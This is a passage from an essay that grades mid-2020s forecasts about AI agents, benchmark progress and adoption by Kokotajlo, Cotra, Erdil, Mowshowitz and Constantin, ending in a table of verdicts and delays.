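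He was right that AI would not stay a tool that only answers questions, a point others debated at the time. He thought it was clear that people would turn models into agents and that nobody could stop them. This was a forecast about people's behaviour, and hobbyists had already confirmed it when he wrote.

### The sceptics

In the same weeks, Sarah Constantin wrote a long sceptical post, which Mowshowitz summarised and disputed. She accepted that a powerful AI with goals of its own could threaten humanity and that someone could build one, but she didn't expect this to happen in the 2020s and thought it unlikely in the 2030s. She argued that such a system would need a model of cause and effect, and would need to keep the same goal when its way of describing the world changed. She thought language models were nowhere near having either ability, and that a system like AutoGPT was a pale imitation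 of an agent.

Her claim was about capability, with deadlines at the end of 2029 and 2039, and it is compatible with any amount of agent training. It would therefore be unfair to mark her wrong just because developers now train their models as agents. She was right about AutoGPT itself. METR's time horizons have grown from minutes to a working week, which counts somewhat against her, because long tasks require a model to keep pursuing a goal. But METR's tasks mostly have clear aims and stable settings, so they don't test what she thought was missing.

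Mowshowitz thought that models would come to understand causes as their general picture of the world improved, without anyone adding that ability on purpose, and that years of tinkering would give them stable goals. Neither forecaster proposed a test that would settle the disagreement before 2029. He also pointed out that "likely not" is a weak assurance about the 2030s, and a grader should score it that way. If she meant a 30% chance, for example, a dangerous system in 2035 would give her a Brier score of 0.49, which is bad but would not refute her forecast.

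Some of Erdil's sceptical shorter-term forecasts have proved too slow. In his median scenario, AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and a single AI company might earn around $30 billion a year in about ten. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, twenty months after he made the forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion by the end of that year. Erdil had hedged both forecasts with "maybe" or "might", so he misjudged the pace of progress without making a firm prediction that failed.

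Erdil and Kokotajlo also found something to bet on. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code but has many ideas for machine learning experiments. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to build and run most of them within four years, leaving him to design the experiments and interpret the results. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within fifteen years. Each agreed to move towards the other's view if he lost.

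This is a better test than most of the scenario because it concerns one person's work, sets different deadlines for the two sides, and will be judged by someone who knows the answer. The four years end in November 2027 at the earliest, but Kokotajlo has very probably won already, since the time horizon in METR's mostly technical tests has reached about a working week. Strictly speaking, only he can confirm this, and he is one of the parties.

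### Tests ahead of errands

Cotra belongs with neither side, and her forecasts show most clearly that capability and adoption can advance at different rates. In late 2023 she helped fund new tests for agents, with tasks that took experts fifteen minutes to a few hours. She expected agents to be halfway to the top scores by the end of 2024 and to reach them in 2026. In early 2025 she judged that progress had been about twice as fast as she had expected.

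Her original forecast now looks better than her correction. After one year, at the end of 2024, the best scores on Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified were roughly halfway to the top (between 35% and 72%). A year later they were close to it (just above 80%).

A commenter had already questioned her about Cybench, pointing out that in a recent evaluation, which didn't include o3, models failed all ten attempts at almost every task that took people more than 40 minutes. Others replied that those times came from the fastest teams in the security competitions that supplied the tasks, and that ordinary professionals would need much longer. The same capability can therefore seem to arrive early or on time, depending on whose speed is used to measure the length of a task.

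Cotra had also expected to have an assistant by then that could book flights, reserve tables and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it. She thought this would come at about the same time as half-hour coding tasks, and before tasks of an hour or more. The assistant didn't arrive as she expected, and she said she had once again overestimated how much people other than programmers would get from AI. If such assistants had arrived along with the fast test results, she wrote, her timelines would have been as short as Kokotajlo's.

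He was less troubled by their absence. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay from 2021, he had dated the age of the AI assistant to the beginning of 2026. For programmers, that date was close, and closer than the one in his later scenario, the third quarter of 2024. In the same exchange he predicted that by the end of 2025 an AI would probably "crush" RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, and write machine learning papers without help, though buggy and unimportant ones. By then the best AI score on RE-Bench was slightly above that of a strong human solution, which falls short of crushing it.

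### Verdicts

In the table, a deadline given as a quarter means the last day of that quarter, and an event's date is the date of public release. "Type" separates claims about how developers train models from claims about what the models can do and how people use them.

| Claim | Deadline | Type | Verdict | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: a model operates a computer by keystrokes and mouse clicks | March 2024 | Capability | True, late | Almost 7 months |
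| Kokotajlo: a developer fine-tunes a model to be an agent | September 2024 | Training | True, late | 22 days, or 6.5 months for a main model explicitly trained by reward |
| Kokotajlo: the training uses "tons of data" | September 2024 | Training | Undecided | 9–10 months if Kimi K2 counts |
| Kokotajlo: the agent is a general-purpose assistant | September 2024 | Capability | True, late | 9–10 months |
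| Kokotajlo: the agent works in the background | September 2024 | Capability | True, late | About 4 months |
| Kokotajlo: a second ChatGPT moment | September 2024 | Adoption | False; later true mainly for programmers | No clear date |
| Kokotajlo: continual training on customers' tasks | September 2025 | Training | Undecided | Unknown |
| Kokotajlo: AI crushes RE-Bench | End of 2025 | Capability | Partly true | None for beating the human standard |
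| Kokotajlo: AI can build and run most of his experiments | November 2027 or later | Capability | Very probably true | Early |
| Cotra: developers train models directly on the work they want done | None | Training | True | Not applicable |
| Cotra: agents are halfway to top scores on new tests | End of 2024 | Capability | Roughly true | None |
| Cotra: an assistant that runs everyday errands well | About the end of 2024 | Adoption | False | No clear date |
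| Erdil: Olympiad gold in about five years | November 2028 | Capability | True | About 40 months early |
| Herd: an internet full of AI agents | April 2024 | Adoption | False | No clear date |
| Mowshowitz: much better agents in two years | April 2025 | Capability | True, but easy | None |
| Mowshowitz: the same without better models | April 2025 | Capability | Undecided | Unknown |
| Constantin: no AI agent that threatens humanity in the 2020s | End of 2029 | Capability | Pending | Not applicable |
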